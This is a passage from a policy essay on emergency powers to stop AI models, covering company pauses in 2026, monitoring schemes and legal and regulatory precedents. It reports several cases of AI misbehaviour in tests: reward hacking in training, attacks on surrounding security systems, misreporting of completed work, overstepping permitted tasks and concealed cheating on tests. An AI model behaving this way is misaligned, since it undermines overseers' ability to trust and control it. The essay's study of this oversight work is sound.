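OpenAI has also developed ways to interrupt a model's individual tasks. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI's next model, Astra, would run under a monitor that stops a task when the model seems to exceed its authority. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, while tasks sent through other companies' software simply stop. The model keeps running for everyone else.

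### Stops on record in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several decisions to stop or delay their own work:

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview, which it rolled back | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
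| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Until each project met them |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

None of these decisions took a model away from customers, so they provide no evidence on how a company board would handle a dangerous model that people already depend on. The companies also don't say in their accounts which person or body made the decisions.

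#### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, says the company paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily.

The Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead wrote new rules and let work that met them continue. It could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that the framework required it to write the rules. Not For Private Gain objects that the company should have had the rules ready. The criticism is fair because the framework anticipated an update before any model reached Critical. OpenAI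 was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Some evidence for this came from a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI itself had set the standard, run the test and decided that the model passed.

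OpenAI also gave its staff a faster way to stop internal work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that check the model's activity during training and testing. The system sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

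Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a stop, whereas a release can go ahead if the advisory group says nothing. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what is used to run the models it watches. This monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI has admitted that its existing monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. A board that meets occasionally can't act so quickly, so its main role in emergencies may be to make sure that staff have this authority and use it.

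#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to that model planned for release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

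Researchers flagged the behaviour and Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made it. The framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The committee could have intervened, but there is no public evidence that it did. The case shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch over safety, but not that anyone could have forced it to if management had been reluctant.

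#### Anthropic's training delays

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the February rollback and the April freeze. Both came before that summer's public incidents, so they are better evidence that a company will stop without outside pressure. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the tasks properly. They returned to an earlier version and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks the model practised on.

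By April, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so training didn't necessarily stop.

Anthropic says its security team led a separate effort, begun in April, that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It mentions no role for its board or the trust in any of the pauses. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. A board that relied on those reviewers would also have been told that the warnings were false alarms.

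Companies may also hold models back without calling it a stop. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic may consider the model too dangerous, or may have built it only for research.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

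Two earlier episodes at OpenAI seem to support the claim that people bypass a safety board whose powers are weak or blunt. In one, in late 2022, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies shared, had reviewed it. AIChief reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed safety processes it knew people were following reliably, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

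Going ahead without approval counts as avoidance only if Microsoft did it to escape a possible refusal, and her reported testimony doesn't establish that. The Bing team may have thought that a limited test didn't count as a deployment, or that someone else had obtained approval. Microsoft was also in a hurry to compete with Google, and might have skipped approval even if the board had been stronger.

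Under any of these explanations, the board was weak because Microsoft could run the model without its permission. If Microsoft had needed a password from the board to start the model, it could not have run the test without approval, either by mistake or on purpose. The test is therefore good evidence that an approval rule needs a technical or legal means of enforcement, but weak evidence about why people break such rules.

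### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In 2023 the main power of OpenAI's nonprofit board was to hire and dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

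The staff's threat to move to Microsoft looks like avoidance, because they could have continued similar work there beyond the nonprofit's authority. The board's only strong measure was extremely disruptive, so directors who just wanted to delay a product would have had to persuade management or risk losing the whole company.

But the directors didn't dismiss Altman to stop a model. According to Lopatto, Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that they dismissed him for a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than for any single act. Ilya Sutskever, another director, had been thinking about his concerns about Altman for around a year. Many employees were loyal to Altman, some were about to sell valuable shares, and the board had barely explained its decision. Employees might therefore have revolted over his dismissal even at a company with no safety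 board.

The board also lacked information. Courthouse News reports that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that another former director told the court the board had little confidence that it was properly informed. A narrower power to delay releases would not have helped with ChatGPT, because the directors didn't know the launch was coming.

Kolter's committee has the narrower power to delay releases, and he testified that nobody pushed back the two times it did so. This is some evidence that people accept a delay more readily than a dismissal. But Kolter chairs the committee, and the delays may have been short or cost the company little. A better test would be a committee keeping a finished flagship model off the market against management's wishes, and there is no public record of that at OpenAI.

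### The board committees in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The committee hears from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not mention any power to stop a release.

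Having the auditor report directly to the committee is useful. OpenAI's directors had no such source in 2023, and an auditor might have questioned the June 2026 decision to let the suspicious test continue. But an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss a problem that develops over two weeks, and Business Standard points out that the accord prescribes no common auditor or testing method.

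A committee could argue that its duty to have problems fixed includes holding a model back, since that is the quickest way to fix some faults. Management could answer that it will fix the fault in the next version. The accord doesn't settle which is right. Directors can give management orders under ordinary company law, but a committee has only the powers the full board delegates to it. The committee's independence may also be fragile. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

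The committee promised in the accord is weaker than the one OpenAI already has. OpenAI's 2025 undertakings explicitly allow its current committee to halt releases, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes about those undertakings. The accord is voluntary, although Trump described it as "morally binding". A signatory can drop its promise, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

The other five companies could easily strengthen the accord by copying OpenAI's clause into their own committees' rules. They could also agree to disclose each use of the power a few months afterward. A committee that had stopped nothing in several years would then at least have to say whether it had found any reason to.

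## How emergency stop powers are justified and limited

OpenAI's board committee can halt a release because the company agreed to let it, but a public official who stops a model overrides the developer, often before a hearing on the evidence. Political writers have long disagreed about whether the law should provide for such powers in advance. American courts have worked for more than a century to define when officials may act before hearing from the owner.

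### Three views of emergency power

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli defended the Roman practice of appointing a temporary dictator in a crisis. He argued that republics act slowly because their councils and magistrates need one another's agreement. If a danger won't wait, a republic with no lawful way to act quickly must either obey its laws and be ruined or break them to save itself. Breaking them may work, but people with worse motives will later cite the example. He concluded that the law should provide for emergencies before they happen.

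A Roman dictator could decide alone and punish without appeal. Machiavelli thought the office was safe because it was brief, dealt only with the danger at hand, and gave no authority to weaken the Senate or change the city's institutions. He also relied on the Romans not being corrupt, which no statute can guarantee.

Rome appointed about ninety dictators in the roughly three hundred years that the office existed, and none overstayed the six-month limit (Ackerman 2004). Sulla and Caesar later ruled Rome as tyrants under the title of dictator, but Machiavelli argued that they owed their power to long military commands and would have found another title. His argument is weaker evidence than the historical record, since he could say that any harmful dictator had seized his authority improperly.

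Applied to AI, Machiavelli's argument favours a stop power that the legislature creates in advance and limits to a particular danger. A later section examines the evidence on whether officials without such a power break or stretch the law. Rome also prevented the official who decided to use the power from holding it. A consul couldn't appoint himself dictator, so he had a reason not to appoint one unless the danger was real. Under both House bills, the secretary who finds that a model is dangerous also issues the order. Congress could instead require a technical body to certify the danger first. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department and might not be independent enough to check the Commerce Secretary.

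In *Chaos and Rules*, written after the September 11 attacks, Gross (2003) argued that the law should not permit the most extreme measures. He thought emergency powers rarely stay confined to emergencies, because new agencies outlast the crisis and judges apply its precedents to ordinary cases. But he also doubted that strict prohibitions would restrain officials who believed the country was in danger.

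His solution is to keep the prohibition and let officials break it openly, at their own risk. The public then decides, through the legislature or an election, whether to punish them or approve what they did. Even if the public approves, the people harmed may receive compensation. Because officials can't be sure of approval, they should hesitate before acting.

The two writers disagree about which kind of precedent is worse. Machiavelli feared that one illegal act would excuse others, while Gross fears that a lawful exception will become normal. Venice, which Machiavelli praised for giving a few citizens emergency authority, gives some support to Gross's view. A note to the translation identifies these citizens as probably the Council of Ten, which Venice created in 1310 to deal with a revolt and made a regular institution in 1355.

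Gross's method would work badly for an AI regulator. The police in his main example, who torture a suspect to find a bomb, can break the law themselves, but an official who wants to stop a hosted model normally needs the developer to shut it down. The developer can refuse an order that the official admits is illegal, and a court wouldn't enforce it. Gross was also writing about violent crises such as war and terrorism, so applying his model to a software flaw goes beyond his argument. But his demand for openness is still useful. In June 2026, officials arguably did what he warns against by stretching an existing law and disclosing little about their reasons.

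Ackerman shares Gross's concern that emergency measures become normal, but considers open lawlessness more dangerous. Officials who have made a virtue of it might stir up more panic to keep their power. He would let the executive declare a lawful emergency that gets harder to extend:

| Period | Approval needed from the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if it isn't in session | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
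| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| After that | 80% |

A government that must keep winning votes has a reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would also give the political minority control over information. He cares more about the principle than the exact numbers, and wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

Under this timetable, Congress would have had to vote on the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 before it ended. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary renew an order every 90 days without a congressional vote.

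Ackerman designed his system for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government mainly needs to reassure a frightened public and support for harsh measures should fade. But a model that can help someone make a more contagious virus is as dangerous in the eighth month as in the first, and by then just over 20% of legislators could end the stop. They would also be voting on the fate of a single company, which would give that company and its rivals a strong reason to lobby them.

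His idea suits a halt that covers many developers better than an order against one model. For a single model, a legislature could keep the escalating standard but apply it to the evidence. A suspicion might justify the first few days, while each renewal would require more thorough testing.

### When American law allows a stop before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which normally requires some kind of hearing first. Courts established the main exceptions in cases about chicken, vitamins and coal.

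In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company, saying the meat had gone bad. The company refused, and the inspectors blocked all business at its warehouse, which took in about $20,000 worth of goods a day. The company argued that frozen poultry would keep for three months, so the city had time for a hearing.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's power to seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. Otherwise, the city would have had to guard the food to stop anyone selling it. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to persuade a jury that the food was unfit. This resembles Gross's idea that officials should act at their own risk, but here the law authorizes what they do. The right to sue also gives owners less protection today, because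 federal officials are now largely immune from such lawsuits against them personally.

The Court called the closure of the whole warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company hadn't pressed that point. The city's power to seize the suspect barrels didn't entitle it to stop trade in wholesome food. An AI regulator that shut down all of a developer's models over a fault in one could face a similar objection.

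The next case went further, because nobody claimed the product was dangerous. Nutrilite was a food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. An early version of its sales booklet suggested that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped conditions from hay fever to deafness. Between September and December 1948, the federal government seized shipments eleven times because it considered the booklet misleading. The seller kept cutting or rewriting the booklet, and officials recommended more seizures after reading the new versions.

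The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) allowed the seizures, holding that a later hearing is enough when only property is at stake. The majority accepted that multiple seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but thought Congress was entitled to put protecting consumers quickly first.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that officials brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the seller and hurt its business before any trial. The majority neither rejected nor addressed this finding. A developer that suspects a stop order is a punishment would have the same complaint, and the case gives it little reason to expect help from a court.

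Of the three, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involves the power closest to an emergency stop power over AI. Congress had told the Interior Secretary to order an immediate halt at any surface mine where an inspector found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. Congress wanted to prevent disasters like the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam holding back coal waste collapsed and killed 124 people.

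A mine operator under a stop order could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the site. A lower court blocked the power despite these limits. It found the criteria too subjective, noting that officials had overturned three orders against one company on appeal. It also wanted the Secretary to answer within 24 hours.

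The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It considered the definition of danger specific enough and saw the three overturned orders as a sign that review was working. It accepted the five-day response time because nobody had shown that it caused harm or that a faster response was practical. But the Court added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result. A legislature therefore has a lot of room to authorize quick stops if it defines the danger and offers a prompt hearing afterwards.

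### Balancing the interests over a suspended model

Courts often decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They consider how much the private party stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help. They weigh these factors against the public interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

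The U.S. Supreme Court held that George Eldridge wasn't entitled to a full hearing before the government stopped his payments. But officials had first told him their reasons, summarized the evidence and let him reply in writing. The decision therefore supports delaying a hearing more clearly than it supports giving no notice.

A developer that goes to court after a regulator suspends its AI model has lost mostly revenue, which a later hearing can protect under *Ewing*. The length of the stop still matters, since a large company can survive a suspension that would bankrupt a start-up with one product. A developer that already sells a model also has a stronger claim than one still waiting for approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

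The next consideration is the risk of a mistake. The Court thought written replies would work for Eldridge because his case depended largely on medical reports and test results. Much of the evidence against an AI model is similar. Another laboratory can enter the same requests, compare the answers and check whether a weaker model gives them too. Sending the developer the evidence and allowing it a few hours to reply would catch some errors with little delay. Anthropic complained that it got only verbal evidence in June, and a written account might have prompted it to compare its model with others sooner. Written replies are less suited to settling how much damage a skilled attacker could do with an ability that nobody has fully explored.

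A regulator's record of past mistakes may not help much in judging how reliable its decisions are. In Eldridge's case, the parties gave reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. An AI regulator that issues two or three orders a year will have too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

The public interest in stopping a deployment without notice depends on how urgent the danger is. If criminals are using the model to attack hospitals, people could die if the stop is delayed by even a few hours. If a researcher has reported a way around the safeguards and there's no sign anyone is using it, giving a day's notice adds much less risk. A careless or hostile developer might use that day to delete records or release the weights, but a law could forbid both from the moment the notice arrives.

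Courts would probably uphold an immediate suspension during the hospital attack, followed by a hearing within days. In the researcher's case, the government should have to send its evidence first or explain why it couldn't wait. A judge might not insist on this, because courts tend to defer to officials on national security, but Congress can require more than the constitutional minimum.

It's less clear how soon the hearing must come. The FRONTIER Act allows 14 days to answer a request for release and limits provisional orders to 45 days, both longer than the periods the Court accepted for mines. The longer periods aren't necessarily unlawful, since the Court never said five days was the maximum. Testing a repaired model may also take longer than inspecting a mine.

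### The 2010 offshore drilling moratorium

Those cases concerned particular products or sites. In 2010 the US government tried to stop a whole industry after one accident, and a court blocked the attempt in less than a month.

The *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Schiff (2010), in *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*, explains that the law allowed the department to suspend drilling that created an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. Companies that supplied and serviced the rigs sued.

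Earthjustice, the environmental group that published *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, supported the drilling halt. Its lawyer David Guest compared it to grounding all 747s after one had crashed. Grounding them all makes sense if a shared design may have caused the crash, but the comparison is weaker for rigs with different equipment and operators.

On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to Russell (2010), in *Moratorium Struck Down*, the moratorium had covered drilling in more than 500 feet of water, and the judge thought the companies were likely to prove it arbitrary. He could not see how the department's findings about one failed rig justified stopping all the others. Because he had faulted its reasoning, the department could try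 again with a better explanation.

The department issued a second moratorium on 12 July, after an appeals court had refused to reinstate the first. It defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth, but it stopped much the same drilling. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt for this, as ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011) records. An appeals court overturned that finding in 2012 because the injunction had blocked only the first moratorium.

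The companies had won in court within weeks, but the drilling halt lasted more than four months, until the department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order on the same facts. An official could get around that rule by finding a few new facts, much as Salazar used a new definition to justify the second moratorium.

The cost fell largely on businesses that had no part in the accident. *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010) describes one group of plaintiffs, the Chouest companies, as having more than 10,000 employees who built and ran vessels and provided other services for offshore work. A federal report that September estimated that the halt had temporarily reduced employment around the Gulf by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

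An AI regulator could face the same problem after a serious incident. Stopping every frontier model would be quicker than finding out which ones share the fault, but officials would need evidence that the others were dangerous too. They would have a good case for stopping two products built on the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were, but a much weaker one for stopping a competitor's model that merely had similar test scores.

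### Free speech

*Ewing* allows a later hearing when only property is at stake. Unlike closing a mine, stopping a chatbot may also restrict speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with it, but not the weights. They expect courts to treat limits on releasing weights, or on access to a hosted model, as an "administrative prior restraint", which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. They believe a carefully written approval law would survive a challenge, though both favour restricting dangerous models. They were writing about approval before release, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether officials could remove a model that millions of people already use to write.

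Courts are more suspicious of restraints that take a long time to reach a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. If a court applied the same rule to a chatbot, 45 days without a judge's decision would be hard to defend. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by letting developers bring constitutional claims immediately.

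A duty to use the narrowest measure that works is meant to protect speech. If a model can break into computer networks, officials can order that ability disabled while leaving people free to use the model for essays and political arguments. This answers most of the free-speech objection when officials can separate the dangerous ability from the rest. If they can't, they may also have to stop lawful speech, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

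The objection remains strong when the supposed danger is the speech itself. The libertarian Cato Institute warns that a government could punish a company for a model that officials consider "too woke" or accuse of spreading misinformation. A law that allows stops only for physical harm, cyberattacks or loss of control would rule out stop orders on those grounds, at least in principle.

### Political misuse

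Officials can still give a safety reason for an order they want for political reasons. The Cato Institute points out that the executive can currently act against an AI company without a specific law, a set threshold or published reasons. It reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

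Written findings are the main safeguard because a court can test them. Salazar had to explain the drilling moratorium, and he lost because his explanation was weak. The export-control law used in June, by contrast, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general statute that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. Cato goes too far when it suggests that a company has no way to reach a court, since the company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. But Cato's complaint is largely right about powers borrowed from laws written for other purposes. A power written specifically to stop AI deployments could include ordinary judicial review.

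Expiry dates also help, because an official who wants to keep punishing a company has to produce a new justification each time. They do less for a small developer that loses its customers during the first order. Compensation for mistaken stops would help such a developer, and Ackerman insists on compensation for people wrongly detained in an emergency. But if the money came from the regulator's own budget, officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

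These limits don't apply when officials threaten an order but never issue it. If a company gives in to a private threat, there is no finding for a judge to review and no order to expire. Cato calls this kind of pressure "jawboning". A law could require officials to tell Congress about every request to delay or withdraw a model, including requests the company accepted. These reports could be confidential at first. They would make repeated pressure easier to notice, but they depend on officials admitting to it, so this objection remains stronger than the others.

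### Vague triggers and evidence that only the developer holds

Developers also object that they can't obey a law if they don't know what will trigger an order, but court precedent weakens this argument. The mining law's definition of danger depended partly on whether a rational person would stay exposed to it while the operator fixed the problem. *Hodel* accepted that test and noted that courts had upheld looser ones, including a law that let regulators act when someone was "unsafe or unfit" to manage a savings association.

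An emergency stop for AI would still be hard to predict. Most people can imagine whether they would stand below a leaking dam, but they have no comparable experience of an AI agent that hides its activity, and experts disagree about which behaviour matters. A regulator could make its trigger more predictable by publishing its tests and the results that would worry it. Developers might then train their models to pass those tests, so the regulator would have to keep some of them secret. A published standard can reduce the uncertainty, but regulators will always need to use some judgment when a danger is unfamiliar.

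The last difficulty is getting the evidence. Chicago's inspectors could open the barrels, and a mine inspector can walk around the site, but the proof that an AI model is dangerous may be in activity logs and internal tests that only its developer has. Making the government prove its case protects developers from arbitrary orders but also gives them a reason to share as little as possible.

Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see this evidence. A legislature could also shift part of the burden of proof, so that once officials had reasonable preliminary evidence, a developer that refused to hand over its logs would lose the benefit of the doubt. That seems fair as long as officials also share their evidence, since the developer can't respond to a test it hasn't seen.

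Access would still not guarantee a correct answer, because a model may distort the test results. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat, and that none reliably admitted it. Even an honest developer could therefore hand over misleading results. At a hearing a few days after a stop order, the regulator would need people with the skills to rerun the tests and access to the suspended model.

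## How aviation, mining, nuclear and driverless-car regulators have used stop powers

Other safety regulators have had stop powers for decades, and official inquiries have examined several cases in which a stop came late or not at all. Some regulators had no power to stop the danger, a problem that giving officials more authority would solve. More authority would not solve the problem in the other cases, where regulators had the power but didn't use it, or made their decision without facts that the company held.

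### Mines and other workplaces

A federal mine inspector in the United States who finds an imminent danger must decide how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to take people out of that area immediately, except for some, such as those needed to fix the problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, the order must be in writing and describe the danger in detail. It applies until an inspector determines that both the danger and the conditions that caused it are gone.

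The operator has 30 days to apply to an independent review commission, which must promptly offer a hearing. While the case is pending, neither the commission nor a court can suspend the order. By contrast, the surface-mining law in *Hodel* lets an operator ask for temporary relief.

Miners' representatives can also ask for a review, including when an inspector lifts an order. An AI law could give a similar right to people at risk from a model that officials have put back into service.

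The mining law has a slower procedure for a danger that isn't yet imminent but that existing technology can't remove. The inspector issues a notice, and the Labor Secretary investigates and offers a public hearing before deciding whether to close the area. This procedure might suit some AI risks better than an emergency order. For example, if no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak, the problem is a lasting one, and officials may have time to hear from both sides before deciding.

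Most other American workplaces come under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is also part of the Labor Department. Its inspectors can't close anything. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* and the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* set out what happens instead:

1. The inspector asks the employer to remove the workers and fix the danger.
2. If the employer refuses, the inspector gets a manager's permission to post a notice of the alleged danger, and tells workers that they can refuse to work there.
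3. Regional managers and the department's lawyers decide whether to go to court.
4. The Labor Secretary asks a federal district court to order people out. If the court acts without notice to the employer, its temporary order lasts at most five days.

Workers can sue if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to go to court. In 2020, workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant tried this over COVID-19. Judge Mannion dismissed the case the next year because no inspector had recommended court action. The right to sue therefore doesn't help much when workers and inspectors disagree about the danger.

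#### How often inspectors use the power

Mine inspectors issue withdrawal orders for several reasons besides imminent danger, including serious negligence and failure to fix a violation on time. *Data Mining Mining Data* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2003) examined safety inspections of underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 and found that about 5% led to a withdrawal order. At least half of the orders ended within a day. A quarter lasted six days or more, and one in twenty lasted at least 112 days, which raised the average to 32 days.

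A withdrawal order also costs an operator far more than the usual fine. The average initial fine for an ordinary citation was $184 in 2002 dollars. Under an order, the operator loses production and must still pay the affected miners for the rest of the shift, and sometimes for part of the next day.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* groups the stronger measures together as "elevated enforcement actions". There were 1,777 nationwide in fiscal 2025, about 2% of all citations and orders, compared with 7,766 in 1988. Reported injuries per hour worked fell by about 80% over the same period. Inspectors may have needed fewer orders because mines became safer, but the figures would look much the same if safer machinery had reduced injuries while inspectors became more lenient.

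Two Labor Department audits suggest that mine inspectors sometimes hold back from ordering people out of a mine. When an operator misses the deadline for fixing a violation, the inspector can extend the deadline or issue such an order. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021) examined how inspectors handle these cases. According to Mondaq's *Inspector General's Findings Introduce New Pressures on MSHA Enforcement*, the auditors counted just over 3,500 orders to leave at a time when more than 50,000 violations were at least a week overdue.

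As Hendrix recounts, the mine agency objected that an overdue violation doesn't always mean a miner is in danger, because the operator may have fenced off the area while waiting for an inspector to return and close the case. That is a good reason not to read the gap as tens of thousands of missed stops. But in a later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026) still listed "appropriately issuing withdrawal orders" among the weaknesses that earlier mine disasters had exposed.

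In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. According to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, its inspectors had issued 48 withdrawal orders there in 2009. Each order addressed a particular violation, and the mine as a whole kept running.

The agency had a stronger measure for mines like this. Once it finds a "pattern of violations", every further violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard triggers a withdrawal order, as Mining Connection explains. Congress created this measure in 1977, but the agency did not use it for more than thirty years. Mining Monthly's *Industry, MSHA helping safety improve* reports that Joe Main, who ran the agency at the time, said it first put mines in this category after tightening its procedures in late 2010.

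Inspectors became much more active after the explosion, using powers they already had. Between April and August 2010, they issued about 200 withdrawal orders during targeted inspections of 111 mines, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*.

Inspectors also sometimes order stops without sufficient grounds. One ordered a Utah coal mine to withdraw its diesel loading vehicles because the drivers couldn't see well enough. In FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), the review commission cancelled the order because the danger wasn't close enough to count as imminent. Its decision came more than a year after the company filed its case.

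#### Do withdrawal orders reduce injuries?

The evidence is weak. Kniesner and Leeth tested more than 200 versions of a statistical model. Accidents at a mine bring more inspectors, which can make it look as though inspections cause accidents, so they also examined whether a mine had fewer injuries after inspectors issued more orders at other mines in the same district.

Only one of the 200 versions met their criteria for a favourable result, and that could easily be due to chance. In that version, a 10% increase in inspections that ended in an order was associated with 1.6% fewer injuries. Even if the effect were real, they calculated that preventing an injury through more inspections would cost about twice what it was worth.

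But their study tested the effect of a few more inspections and orders at mines that inspectors already visited every quarter and could already close. Inspectors had the power to close every mine in the data, so the study can't show what would happen if they lost it.

Other studies have more encouraging results on enforcement in general. *Government regulation of occupational safety* (Boden, 1985) estimated that 25% more inspections at 535 coal mines in the mid-1970s would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. *Regulation enforcement* (2022) found that higher penalties alone didn't make mines safer, but that more inspections at those higher penalties did. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries fell by 20% after a mine was cited for a "flagrant" violation, which carried a fine of up to $220,000. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, since a mine is likely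 to get such a fine after an unusually bad period.

None of these three studies separates the effect of the power to stop work from the effects of inspections and fines, and comparing mines with other workplaces doesn't either. The law requires four full inspections of every underground mine each year, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023). OSHA and its state partners expected to have about 1,720 inspectors for 144 million workers in 2026, or one for every 84,000, Safety+Health reports. Kniesner and Leeth put the mine agency's enforcement budget per coal worker at more than 150 times OSHA's. If safety improved faster in mines than in factories, the extra inspections alone could explain the difference.

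Comparing states would be a better test. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that 10 of the 21 states that ran their own workplace-safety programmes could shut down dangerous work without a court order. In seven of those 10, an inspector could do so alone. The 10 states have the same kinds of factories and building sites as the other 11, so a researcher could compare how quickly employers removed similar dangers.

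GAO couldn't do this because nobody had recorded how often inspectors found imminent dangers, how quickly employers gave in, or how long court orders took. An Alaskan official told the auditors that employers often fixed a serious hazard immediately because they knew the inspector could stop the work. That is plausible, but GAO reports that OSHA officials later said their own authority was sufficient. If most employers cooperate when an inspector asks, the missing power matters only for the few who refuse. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by recording every request to suspend a model and how long the developer took to respond.

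### Davis-Besse: a shutdown order that officials never issued

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down immediately. It did so in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The evidence was less clear at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

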